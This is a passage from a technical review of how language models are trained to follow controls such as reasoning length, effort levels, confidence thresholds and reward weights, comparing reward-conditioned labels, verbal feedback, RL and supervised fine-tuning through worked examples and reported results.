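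Labelling also took much less compute, at 153 GPU hours with two extra rounds, against 1,477 for RL. Most of the saving came from using one labelled model for all five ways of weighing the two qualities, whereas RL needed a separate model for each, at roughly 295 GPU hours per model. But even a single RL model took about twice as many GPU hours as the labelled model.

### Feedback in words

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces scores with written critiques, which, unlike a score of 0.7, can identify what was wrong with an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered maths problems, and GPT-5-nano reviewed the answers. The researchers put each review before its problem, between markers meaning "expected feedback", and trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce the answer that had received that review. To get a good answer from the trained model,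 a user puts a favourable review before the problem.

One training pass over the model's original answers raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to only 28.8%, while fine-tuning on only the correct answers reached 30.4%. Luo and colleagues then ran repeated rounds in which the model generated answers conditioned on positive reviews, received fresh reviews of those answers, and trained on the results. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% GRPO reached using numerical scores from the same reviewer. The match depended on the training schedule, since the model reached only 35.3% when it took one training step per batch of new answers instead of four on a larger batch.

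The method still used some scores and filtering. The initial data included one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, so the researchers had to know which answers were correct, and they used numerical scores to pick out the positive reviews.

They also tested on MATH500 whether the model obeyed its reviews:

| Review in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
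| Accurate, clear, concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete, unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct, slightly verbose, superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

In the first two rows, telling the model to expect a bad review lowered its score far below the base model's 63.8%, while telling it to expect a good one did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 76% to 78% whichever review it was told to expect. It already understood the words, so a model can understand a review without having learned to use it as a control.

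The other columns match the reviews less closely. The last review describes the answer as correct, but accuracy was nearly 15 points lower than with the first. The second doesn't mention code, but more than half of the answers contained some. This is probably because, in the training data, answers with superfluous code tended to be worse and incoherent answers tended to contain code. The model learns everything that correlates with a label, including things the user didn't ask for. A numerical label for length has the same weakness if, for example, the long outputs in the data come mostly from hard problems.

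Length caused the worst failure. When the positive reviews included praise for concision, answers got shorter each round and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the model writes a short answer, the reviewer calls it concise, and training on that answer makes the next ones shorter still. Without length-related reviews, answers grew steadily longer, as they do in GRPO training on maths. A token-count label shouldn't drift the way "concise" did, because 500 tokens is the same length in every round, while "concise" can describe ever shorter answers.

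*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that such training may also teach models to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

### When a high score was luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always pays 1, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays 0.5 on average, so the safe action is twice as good. Let the training data contain 1,000 attempts at each:

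- 1,000 safe actions with the label 1
- about 950 gambles with the label 0
- about 50 gambles with the label 10

Every attempt labelled 10 is a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles and scores 0.5 on average. More data doesn't help, because a safe action never gets the label 10. RL that compares average rewards avoids this mistake, because over many samples the gamble does worse than the safe action, and training makes gambling less likely.

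Luo and colleagues show that conditioning on a label gives the policy that maximises the average of $\log P(\text{label} \mid x, y)$, minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In the gamble, a model that has learned the data correctly therefore picks whatever gives it a chance of scoring exactly 10, regardless of how much it scores when it misses.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested a similar case in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always gave a reward of 1, while another gave 1 half the time but averaged −2.5. Asked for the best it could do, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while a standard RL method and their own corrected version both got 1.0. They point out that the usual benchmarks don't reveal the problem because they involve little chance.

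Asking for 1 instead of 10 solves the problem in the first example, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case where no request works. Suppose a good action wins 95% of the time and a bad one 5%, but the agent that collected the data chose the bad one 95% of the time. The two actions then account for equal numbers of wins. A model asked to win therefore picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its attempts, when always picking the good action would win 95%.

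They prove that the method works under three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From the starting point, the requested total reward turns up in the data with probability at least $\alpha$.
- **Near-determinism.** At each step, the probability that an action has anything other than its usual result is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by the amount of each reward received, as in the upside-down algorithm.

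For attempts of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall between the reward requested and the reward obtained is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If chance plays no part, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the score requested, provided the data contains it. To get the best possible behaviour, the user also has to know which score to request. In the gamble, with rewards divided by 10 to fit the scale, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.025, because half of the attempts are gambles and a twentieth of those succeed. The bound is then 2.1, which is uninformative because the largest possible reward is 1. A rare score makes $\alpha$ small, so the highest scores in the data are the least reliable ones to request.

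Paster and colleagues state the condition differently. A model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an attempt met the goal reveals nothing more about how the environment behaved. Only 5% of gambles score 10, so knowing that an attempt scored 10 reveals that its gamble was lucky, and 10 fails the test. They propose grouping attempts by what the agent did, in a way that carries no information about luck, and labelling each attempt with its group's average reward. The gamble then gets the label 0.5 and the safe action 1, so asking for the highest label produces the safe action. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as labels. On the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum score was 1.0, the group labels raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81.

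This problem mostly doesn't affect reasoning length, because counting an output's tokens gives the same number every time, but it may affect correctness. Suppose a scorer gives 1 for a right answer, 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and the model can only guess at some questions, with a 10% chance of being right. On those questions, the only outputs labelled 1 are lucky guesses. Asked for a score of 1 on a new question of this kind, the model will guess, although "I don't know" scores three times as much on average. A noisy judge also adds luck to the scores, which a developer can reduce by averaging several of the judge's scores for each output.

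### Asking for more than the data contains

If no output in the data scored above 8, Bayes' rule doesn't define a distribution over outputs for a request of 10, because $P(r \mid x)$ is zero and the formula divides by it. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network extends the pattern it has seen. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an agent that has hit a ball at a few different speeds and should be able to work out that more speed takes more force. Yang and colleagues found that the scores their models obtained rose with the scores requested, and think this could extend to requests above the training data. It can't extend indefinitely, and the training gives no indication of where it stops. Quark can't be given such a request, because it has no token above the top one.

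Repeated rounds of sampling are a safer way to reach higher scores. Say the scores in the first round follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. About one output in 44 scores above 7. If the model learns to reproduce the best fifth of its outputs under a top label, about one in nine of its outputs under that label will score above 7, because all the outputs above 7 were in that fifth. Adding these outputs to the data raises the score needed for the top label, and the next round starts from there. Asking for too high a score does little harm, because the developer labels each output with the score it actually got.

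There is fairly strong evidence that repeating the process helps. In the Quark comparison, toxicity was 0.194 when the new text came from the improved model conditioned on its top token, and 0.291 when it always came from the original model. With verbal feedback, the first round gained less than two points on maths and the later rounds gained almost ten. Both methods still rely on the model sometimes writing something better than its current best by chance.

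Training rounds that aim only for the top score can also weaken the model's control at lower scores. Srivastava and colleagues trained on only the best attempts, and warn that an agent trained this way may stop obeying requests for low rewards. This hardly matters if low scores mean toxic text, but people do use the low setting on an effort scale, so a developer who wants it to keep working has to keep sampling and training on it. Sampling evenly across scores has a drawback too, since Quark's toxicity under the top token was higher, at 0.286, when it sampled with random tokens.

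## Teaching a control by reward alone

To teach a control by reward alone, a developer puts a setting of the reward function in the prompt, such as a target length or a penalty per token, and uses RL to train the model on the reward that this setting produces. This differs from reward-conditioned training, where the label in the prompt records the score an output received. When a control is taught by reward alone, no one writes example answers for each setting. The model generates its own answers, and the reward favors short ones more when the target length is low than when it is high, so the model scores better on average if it adjusts its answers to the setting.

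### The signal in the prompt and in the reward

With a question $q$, a control signal $c$ and an output $y$, RL maximises the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,c}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)}\left[r(q,c,y)\right]$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(q,c,y)-\bar r(q,c)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q,c)\right]$$

$\bar r(q,c)$ is the average reward for question $q$ under signal $c$. GRPO estimates it from a group of outputs. SFT uses the same $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ term, but takes $y$ from a dataset and weights every demonstration equally.

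The control signal $c$ has to appear in the prompt and affect the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on $c$, using it can't improve the best policy. If the prompt omits $c$, the model can only learn one behaviour that does tolerably well across all the settings. Even when both conditions are met, the model may not learn to use $c$, because the difference in reward can be too small or too rare to learn from.

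### An example with two behaviours

Suppose a model can do only two things, A and B, and the user wants each half the time. The signal $c$ is $+1$ when the user wants A and $-1$ when the user wants B. The model does A with probability $\sigma(\beta + wc)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets how common A is in general, and $w$ sets how strongly the signal affects the choice. At the start $w=0$, so the model does A with probability $p=\sigma(\beta)$ whatever the user wants. The reward is 1 when the model does what the user wants and 0 otherwise.

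When the user wants A, the model does A with probability $p$, and each success increases $w$ by $1-p$. When the user wants B, the model does B with probability $1-p$, and each success increases $w$ by $p$. The expected gradient on $w$ under RL is therefore $p(1-p)$ in both cases.

Under SFT, every example in the dataset shows the right behaviour. The push is $1-p$ when the user wants A and $p$ when the user wants B, so the average is $\tfrac12$ for any $p$.

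GRPO usually also divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups where successes or failures are rare. The last column shows the expected gradient with this division and groups of eight outputs.

| Starting probability of A | SFT | RL | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.026 |

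RL's gradient is half of SFT's if the model already does A half the time, but about 50 times smaller if it does A once in a hundred tries. The division helps, but at that rate about 92% of the groups contain no A and contribute nothing to the gradient.

SFT has a second advantage when A is rare. Its gradient on $\beta$ is $\tfrac12-p$, so it also makes A more common across all requests. RL's gradient on $\beta$ starts at zero, because making A more common helps one kind of request exactly as much as it hurts the other. RL can therefore start only by changing $w$, the weight on the signal. As $w$ grows, A becomes more common when the user wants it, which increases the gradient on $w$ and speeds up learning.

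Controls on reasoning length usually start near the top row of the table, because output lengths vary enough that almost every group contains some outputs closer to the requested length than others.

### L1 and a target number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 on about 40,000 maths problems, each with a final answer but no worked reasoning. They added "Think for N tokens" to every problem and drew N at random between 100 and 4,000. Because N doesn't depend on the problem, the model can't guess it from the question and has to read it. The reward for an output of $n$ tokens is

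$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|N-n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At this rate, running 100 tokens over the target costs 0.03 points, so it pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. A miss of 3,333 tokens costs as much as a wrong answer. Aggarwal and Welleck trained for 700 steps and did not tune the 0.0003 extensively.

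A user who mainly wants to limit cost has no reason to ask for an exact length. For this case, they trained the model for another 120 steps with a different reward:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\text{clip}\left(\alpha(N-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\right)$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, one 500 tokens under earns 0.65, and one 1,000 tokens over still earns 0.2. A hard cut-off at the limit would give zero reward to every output over it, so GRPO couldn't distinguish small overruns from large ones. This version, L1-Max, was as accurate as the same underlying model trained without length requests, and often used up to half as many tokens as the exact-length version.

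The comparison method, S1, controls the length of the reasoning without changing the model's weights. It cuts the reasoning off at the limit, or inserts the word "Wait" if the model starts to finish early. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions of L1 solved more than twice as many problems as S1, a difference of 20 to 25 percentage points. This shows that a model trained to fit its reasoning into a budget does better than one that is cut off in the middle. It doesn't show that RL beats demonstrations, because Aggarwal and Welleck didn't train a version on examples of the right length.

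L1 also did well against models that don't produce long reasoning. At about 750 tokens per problem, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths benchmarks, against 41.0% for the non-reasoning model it descends from. With slightly longer outputs, it scored 47.8%, against 45.6% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The exact-length version scored lower, at 41.2% and 42.2% in the same two comparisons.

The model changes how it reasons as well as when it stops. Relative to length, words that signal self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. The reward has no term for checking, so the model presumably learned to check more because checking is a good use of extra tokens.

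### DeepSeek's effort scale

L1's user has to know how many tokens a problem deserves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a control that sets how much each token costs and leaves the length to the model. The system prompt gives an effort level $c$ between 1 and 100, and the reward for an output with $\ell$ reasoning tokens includes the penalty

$$r_{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(c)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\},\qquad k(c)=k_0\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})/\tau}$$

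$L$ is a reference length and $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction. The coefficient $k(c)$ is largest at the lowest effort level used in training, $c_{\min}$, and falls exponentially as effort rises. A smaller $\tau$ makes it fall faster, which separates the effort levels more.

The exponential has a purpose. Suppose the chance of solving a problem after $\ell$ tokens is $1-e^{-\ell/s}$, where a larger $s$ means a problem that needs longer reasoning. Leaving the cap aside, the model does best at the length that maximises

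$$1-e^{-\ell/s}-k(c)\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

At that length, one more token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs:

$$\frac{1}{s}\,e^{-\ell/s}=\frac{k(c)}{L}$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for $k(c)$ gives

$$\ell^*=s\ln\frac{L}{s\,k_0}+\frac{s}{\tau}\,(c-c_{\min})$$

The best length therefore rises linearly with effort. The table shows this for invented values, with $s = 2{,}000$ tokens, $L = 10{,}000$, $k_0 = 1$, and $c_{\min} = \tau = 25$.

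| Effort | Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Best length | Chance of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 3,219 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.037 | 5,219 | 93% |
| 75 | 0.014 | 7,219 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 9,219 | 99% |

Each step of 25 adds 2,000 tokens. If the penalty instead fell linearly between the same two end values, the three steps would add about 760, 1,240 and 4,000 tokens, so most of the increase would come at the top of the scale.

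The slope $s/\tau$ also means that a hard problem gets more extra tokens per point of effort than an easy one. DeepSeek's measurements fit this. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the average output from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 on AIME 2026, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex 2025. Accuracy also rose far more on Apex, from 25.3% to 65.6%. The average across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. Efforts of 60 to 80 achieve most of the accuracy gain with less than half the tokens used at maximum effort. The public service offers only three settings: low (50, the middle of the scale), high (75) and max (100).

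DeepSeek presents the derivation as a rough local argument, and it does not always hold. Once an output reaches the cap, further tokens add no penalty. The wording of the effort line can also directly change how the model reasons, regardless of the penalty.

During training, DeepSeek samples several outputs for the same prompt at each of several effort levels, and compares each output only with others at its own level. With the numbers in the table, a correct 4,000-token answer would earn 0.6 at effort 25 and 0.98 at effort 100. If all levels were pooled into one group, outputs at effort 100 would tend to beat the average just because they were penalized less per token. The resulting updates would cancel out over many samples, since making every sampled output more likely leaves the policy unchanged on average, but they would add noise.

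DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doesn't clearly show that reward alone can teach a control. Its post-training starts with an SFT stage, whose description doesn't say whether the examples included the effort line. If they did, the model had already trained on the control before reinforcement learning began. The final stage then trains the model to match the token probabilities of more than 40 teacher models on text that the model itself writes. Some of the released model's response to the effort line may therefore come from imitating teachers that already had the control.

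### e1 and effort relative to the problem

A fixed penalty per token discourages reasoning most on problems that need a lot of it. With the invented numbers above, a problem with an $s$ of 12,000 gains only 0.080 points from its first 1,000 tokens at effort 25, while those tokens incur a penalty of 0.1, so below the cap, the best response is not to reason at all.

*e1* avoids this by setting a separate length limit for each problem. The prompt ends with a line such as "Let's spend 60% effort", and the model writes 16 outputs. The limit is the average length of the correct ones, multiplied by 2.5 and then by the requested fraction. A correct output under the limit earns one point, and any other output earns nothing.

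If three correct outputs are 800, 2,000 and 3,200 tokens long, their average is 2,000, so full effort allows 5,000 tokens and all three earn the point. At 60% effort the limit is 3,000, and the longest earns nothing. At 20% the limit is 1,000, and only the shortest earns the point. On a problem where correct solutions are ten times as long, the limits would be ten times as high.

At 40% effort, the limit equals the group's average length. At that setting and below, training keeps favouring outputs shorter than average, which lowers the average and therefore the limit. Lengths fell throughout training, roughly as a power law, so "50% effort" doesn't stand for a fixed amount of reasoning. The researchers calibrated the scale afterwards on 45 problems, so that a user who asks for half the tokens gets roughly half of what full effort would produce. The average relative error was 11%.

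e1 gives good evidence that the reward taught the control. The researchers started from models that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1, and at the beginning of training these models wrote about the same amount at every effort level. They could presumably make some sense of "50% effort" as English, but it had no visible effect on their reasoning. After 1,000 steps, both length and accuracy rose overall with the number. The trained models also matched the accuracy of the models they started from with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens.

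The researchers then replaced the effort line with one saying how many points a correct answer was worth, from one to five. Nothing in "3 points" says how long to think, but the model learned to reason longer for more points. The shape of the reward mattered much more. They kept the points line and tried an ordinary length penalty, a fixed rate per token divided by the number of points:

- With a rate of 0.0001, outputs got shorter but were about equally short for every number of points.
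- With a rate of 0.001, the model did respond to the points, but within a narrow range and with fewer than 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

In both cases the reward depended on the signal, and with the lower rate the model still didn't learn to read it.

### SABER's four modes

*SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used RL without a warm start to teach a model four modes, with only 2,000 maths and coding problems. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already reason at length. DeepThink sets no token limit, CoreThink and FastThink each state one in the system prompt, and NoThink supplies an empty reasoning block and asks for a direct answer.

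L1 draws its targets at random, but SABER bases each problem's limit on how many tokens the starting model used on it:

| Starting model's reasoning | Limit in training |
|---|---|
| up to 4,096 tokens | 128 |
| 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | 4,096 |
| more than 16,384 tokens | none |

The problems that the starting model got wrong, about 40% of the total, had looser limits. Half kept a limit matching their original length, and half had no limit. Every problem also appeared a second time in NoThink mode. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus 0.4 for exceeding the limit and minus one for badly formatted output. Another 0.4 is subtracted if the reasoning is less than a fifth as long as the starting model's or more than 1.2 times as long. The lower bound should stop the model from collecting the reward with almost no reasoning.

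On MATH, a large set of competition problems, the trained modes came out in the right order:

| Mode | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.6% | 7,866 | 92.4% | 7,838 |
| DeepThink | 85.2% | 4,748 | 92.9% | 5,763 |
| CoreThink | 84.3% | 3,045 | 91.2% | 2,557 |
| FastThink | 83.5% | 2,719 | 87.2% | 1,478 |
| Starting model, no reasoning | 65.5% | 0 | 79.7% | 0 |
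| NoThink | 76.9% | 0 | 85.5% | 0 |

The token counts cover only the reasoning block, so they don't show whether NoThink answers contain reasoning of their own.

In the smaller model, FastThink and CoreThink differ by only about 11% in length. FastThink's limit is apparently 128 tokens, but its outputs average more than twenty times that. The reward probably explains much of this. If the starting model used 3,000 tokens on a problem, the rule against very short reasoning sets a minimum of 600, so no output can satisfy both that rule and the 128-token limit. A 100-token output and a 2,000-token output each lose 0.4 in reward, and the longer one is more likely to be correct. The same conflict affects every problem with a 128-token limit on which the starting model used more than 640 tokens.

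Tying the limit to the problem may also have weakened the control, because a model that can judge a problem's difficulty from the question can often guess the limit without reading it. Still, the lowered limits clearly helped. When Zhao and colleagues gave every problem a limit that matched its original length, the modes hardly differed, with FastThink averaging 4,583 tokens and DeepThink 5,261.

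### A confidence threshold for answering

Reward alone can also teach controls that have nothing to do with length. Suppose a user wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure, and "I don't know" otherwise. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $a$, answering earns on average

$$a-(1-a)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{a-t}{1-t}$$

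This is positive exactly when $a$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, so a model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 on average by answering. At 0.5, the penalty is 1, and the same model would gain 0.2.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way with GRPO. They drew $t$ at random for each problem and stated the whole scoring rule in the prompt. This didn't work, because the model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero, where wrong guesses aren't penalized. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once and switched to a design in which the model outputs its confidence and an external rule compares it with the threshold.

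He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Take a group of eight answers, six correct and two wrong:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | After subtracting the mean: correct / wrong | After also dividing: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.28 / −0.83 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
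| 0.9 | 9 | +2.5 / −7.5 | +0.58 / −1.73 |

Subtracting the mean leaves a ninefold difference between the thresholds, and the division removes it. This happens in any group with only two different rewards. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals keep some trace of the threshold, and these were rare in training and became rarer.

He and colleagues dropped the division. That left a large penalty at high thresholds, which made training unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards in a group by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds early, but its refusal rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it hardly learned to distinguish them. The reward is then $1-t$ for a correct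 answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so the gap between them is 1 at every threshold.

With these changes, the control worked. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the refusal rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. There is strong evidence that the division caused the earlier failure, although it comes from only one training run per setting. Restoring the division made the refusal rates for different thresholds overlap again, and doubling the group size while keeping the division didn't help.

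The study applied RL directly to base models, with no separate SFT stage. The prompt stated the threshold in plain English, but a model trained only to answer correctly barely changed its behaviour when given the same prompt, so the wording alone does not explain the effect.

Adherence is weaker than separation. A user who asks for 90% accuracy should get at least that, but accuracy averaged 81%. Most of the shortfall comes from tests of factual recall, such as SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold. Having the model state its confidence and applying the threshold outside the model remains a serious alternative. On a score that combines accuracy with the number of questions answered, this alternative did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153) and worse with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.146 against 0.188).

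The same arithmetic may explain why e1 learned nothing about points from the length penalty. When every output in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both the rate and the number of points. The model gets the same push towards short outputs whatever the prompt says. e1's own reward doesn't have this problem, because the effort level decides which outputs earn the point. L1's target also changes which output is best, since a 500-token answer scores higher than a 2,000-token one under one request and lower under another. DeepSeek's effort level only changes the size of a penalty, so it could have the same problem, though the description of its method mentions subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation.

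### Weights on several rewards

A user may also want to choose between qualities that conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability, as opposed to training a model towards one fixed balance that the developer has chosen. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward is the same weighted sum of the scores for each quality:

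$$r=\sum_m w_m\,r_m$$

The weights change which output is best. For example, a blunt refusal may score highest when harmlessness has 80% of the weight, but not when it has 20%. Yang and colleagues' *Rewards-in-Context* asked for particular scores instead, which, unlike using weights, requires knowing the range each score can take.

Choosing which weights to train on is harder. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on even weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it made the model give much the same balance whatever the user asked for, and training mostly on lopsided weights restored the range. Their method therefore keeps a probability distribution over weights and repeatedly shifts it during training towards those where the current model gets the least reward. On most of their tasks, this gave better trade-offs than the other methods they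 compared. It took about nine GPU hours, a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

A weighted sum can't express every compromise, though. Suppose a model could give an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, one with those scores reversed, or a balanced one that scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights, either extreme earns 0.5 and the balanced answer earns 0.45. Any other weights favour one of the extremes even more. A model that maximised this reward would never give the balanced answer, even to a user who asked for 50% of each.

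## How many samples each method needs, and when reward alone never starts

A demonstration gives the model a whole output to learn from, while a score is only one number about an output the model wrote itself. But learning a control may not take much information, so the common argument that RL therefore needs far more samples than supervised fine-tuning may not hold here. The bigger obstacle for reward alone is that it can't reinforce behaviour the model never produces.

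### How much information a score carries

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a precise version of the argument. In the RL gradient, each attempt contributes $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ multiplied by its advantage $A$, the output's score minus the group's average. The first factor depends only on the model and its output, so information about what the developer wants can come only through $A$. If $A$ can take $B$ different values, each attempt provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits of that information. With a pass-or-fail score, it provides at most one bit, however long the output is.

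Every token of a demonstration contains information. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss on fine-tuning data at around one bit per token, so a 4,000-token demonstration could contain about 4,000 bits. This is an upper limit, because it counts everything the model would need to memorise the text word for word. A model could plausibly absorb that much, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights have room for about three bits per token of its training text.

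One bit per attempt is also an upper limit, and RL reaches it only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the score carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At a success rate of 1% this is 0.08 bits, so one bit takes about 12 attempts. At 0.1% it takes about 88.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a toy experiment in which the blogger bledden trained small models to memorise one number out of $N$, over 60 training runs. The supervised models needed about the same number of examples for every $N$, while the models trained on "right" or "wrong" needed a number that grew in proportion to $N$. Identifying one number out of 1,000 takes only ten bits of information, but nearly every guess is wrong, and a wrong guess rules out just one number. Even a guesser that never repeated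 itself would need about 500 tries on average.

For language models, *SRPO* (2026) reports that training with feedback on every token reaches the same performance as pass-or-fail RL in 10 to 100 times fewer updates. That feedback gives the model more information than a demonstration does, because the model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

The limit rises with the number of values the score can take. L1's reward depends on the exact number of tokens, and a score with 1,000 possible values could carry up to ten bits of information.

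### A control may need only a few bits

Most of the information in a demonstration has nothing to do with the control. A short answer written to teach "low effort" also contains a particular solution, wording and layout. If the model can already reason briefly, moderately or at length, it only has to learn which label goes with which behaviour. There are six ways to match three labels to three behaviours, so the correct matching contains about 2.6 bits of information. Training needs far more than three attempts to learn this, and the model also has to discover which behaviours are relevant, but this is still far less to learn than a new ability.

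Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little a model has to change for RL to work. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a handful of numbers that scale fixed, randomly chosen adjustments to its weights. On a set of school maths problems, they compared GRPO with SFT on written solutions:

| Numbers trained | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
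| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The RL runs made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Those 90,000 attempts gave at most 90,000 bits of reward. The 13 trained numbers take up only 208 bits.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. In support of this, they also found that the untrained model scores 88% on these problems in a different evaluation setup, so part of the gain from 76% probably came from presenting answers in a way that suited the scorer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about learning to reason, but more relevant to controls, which also mostly change how a model uses abilities it already has.

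Morris and colleagues attribute SFT's poor results to irrelevant detail in the demonstrations. SFT has to fit every token, and 13 numbers can't hold that much detail. In RL, features of an output that don't affect the score appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel over many samples. SFT's poor results may be due more to these particular demonstrations than to SFT in general. The written solutions came from outside the model, and they note that training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. Hewitt and colleagues did teach Gemma new words from demonstrations by training only one embedding per word, which is also a very small change. All the experiments with 13 numbers were on maths, and Llama models responded less than Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

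Thinking Machines Lab found a similar result with a larger add-on of three million parameters, with nearly all of the model still frozen. On maths, RL with the add-on did as well as RL on all the weights. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information, less than the add-on could hold. Neither study trained a model to follow a control. Together they make it plausible that RL can change a model's behaviour without much information, provided the model can already do what is rewarded.

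### Groups in which every attempt fails

Thinking Machines Lab also points out that if the starting model never earns any reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

The same happens within a single GRPO group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) includes a short proof that a group with identical scores contributes nothing to the gradient. For a group of $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

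$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

which is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. The table gives this chance for a control with a pass-or-fail reward.

| How often the model produces the behaviour | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.016% | 0.064% |

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because a group of 64 takes eight times as many attempts as a group of eight. With either group size, the model has to make about $1/p$ attempts for each success.

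Suppose a training step uses 256 prompts with 16 attempts at each. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, about four groups per step contain a success. If 0.001% succeed, the model produces about one success every 24 steps, and the unrelated updates in between could undo what it learned from that success. With a written request that elicits the behaviour once in 20 tries, 34% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

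Controls on reasoning length mostly avoid this problem. Under L1's reward, even a group of eight wrong answers gets different scores if their lengths differ.

Changing the RL algorithm doesn't help when the starting model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Two of the methods estimate how useful each intermediate step was, and the researchers trained those about five times longer in case they were slow to start. The success rate was still zero at the end of training with all four methods, though they all worked on a version of the task that the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

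There is also some evidence that a model that has started learning improves more slowly when all its attempts at some problems fail. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training methods and found that relative performance was worse where more problems had only failed attempts, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation is across checkpoints, which aren't independent of each other, so it is weaker evidence than a correlation of that size would usually be.
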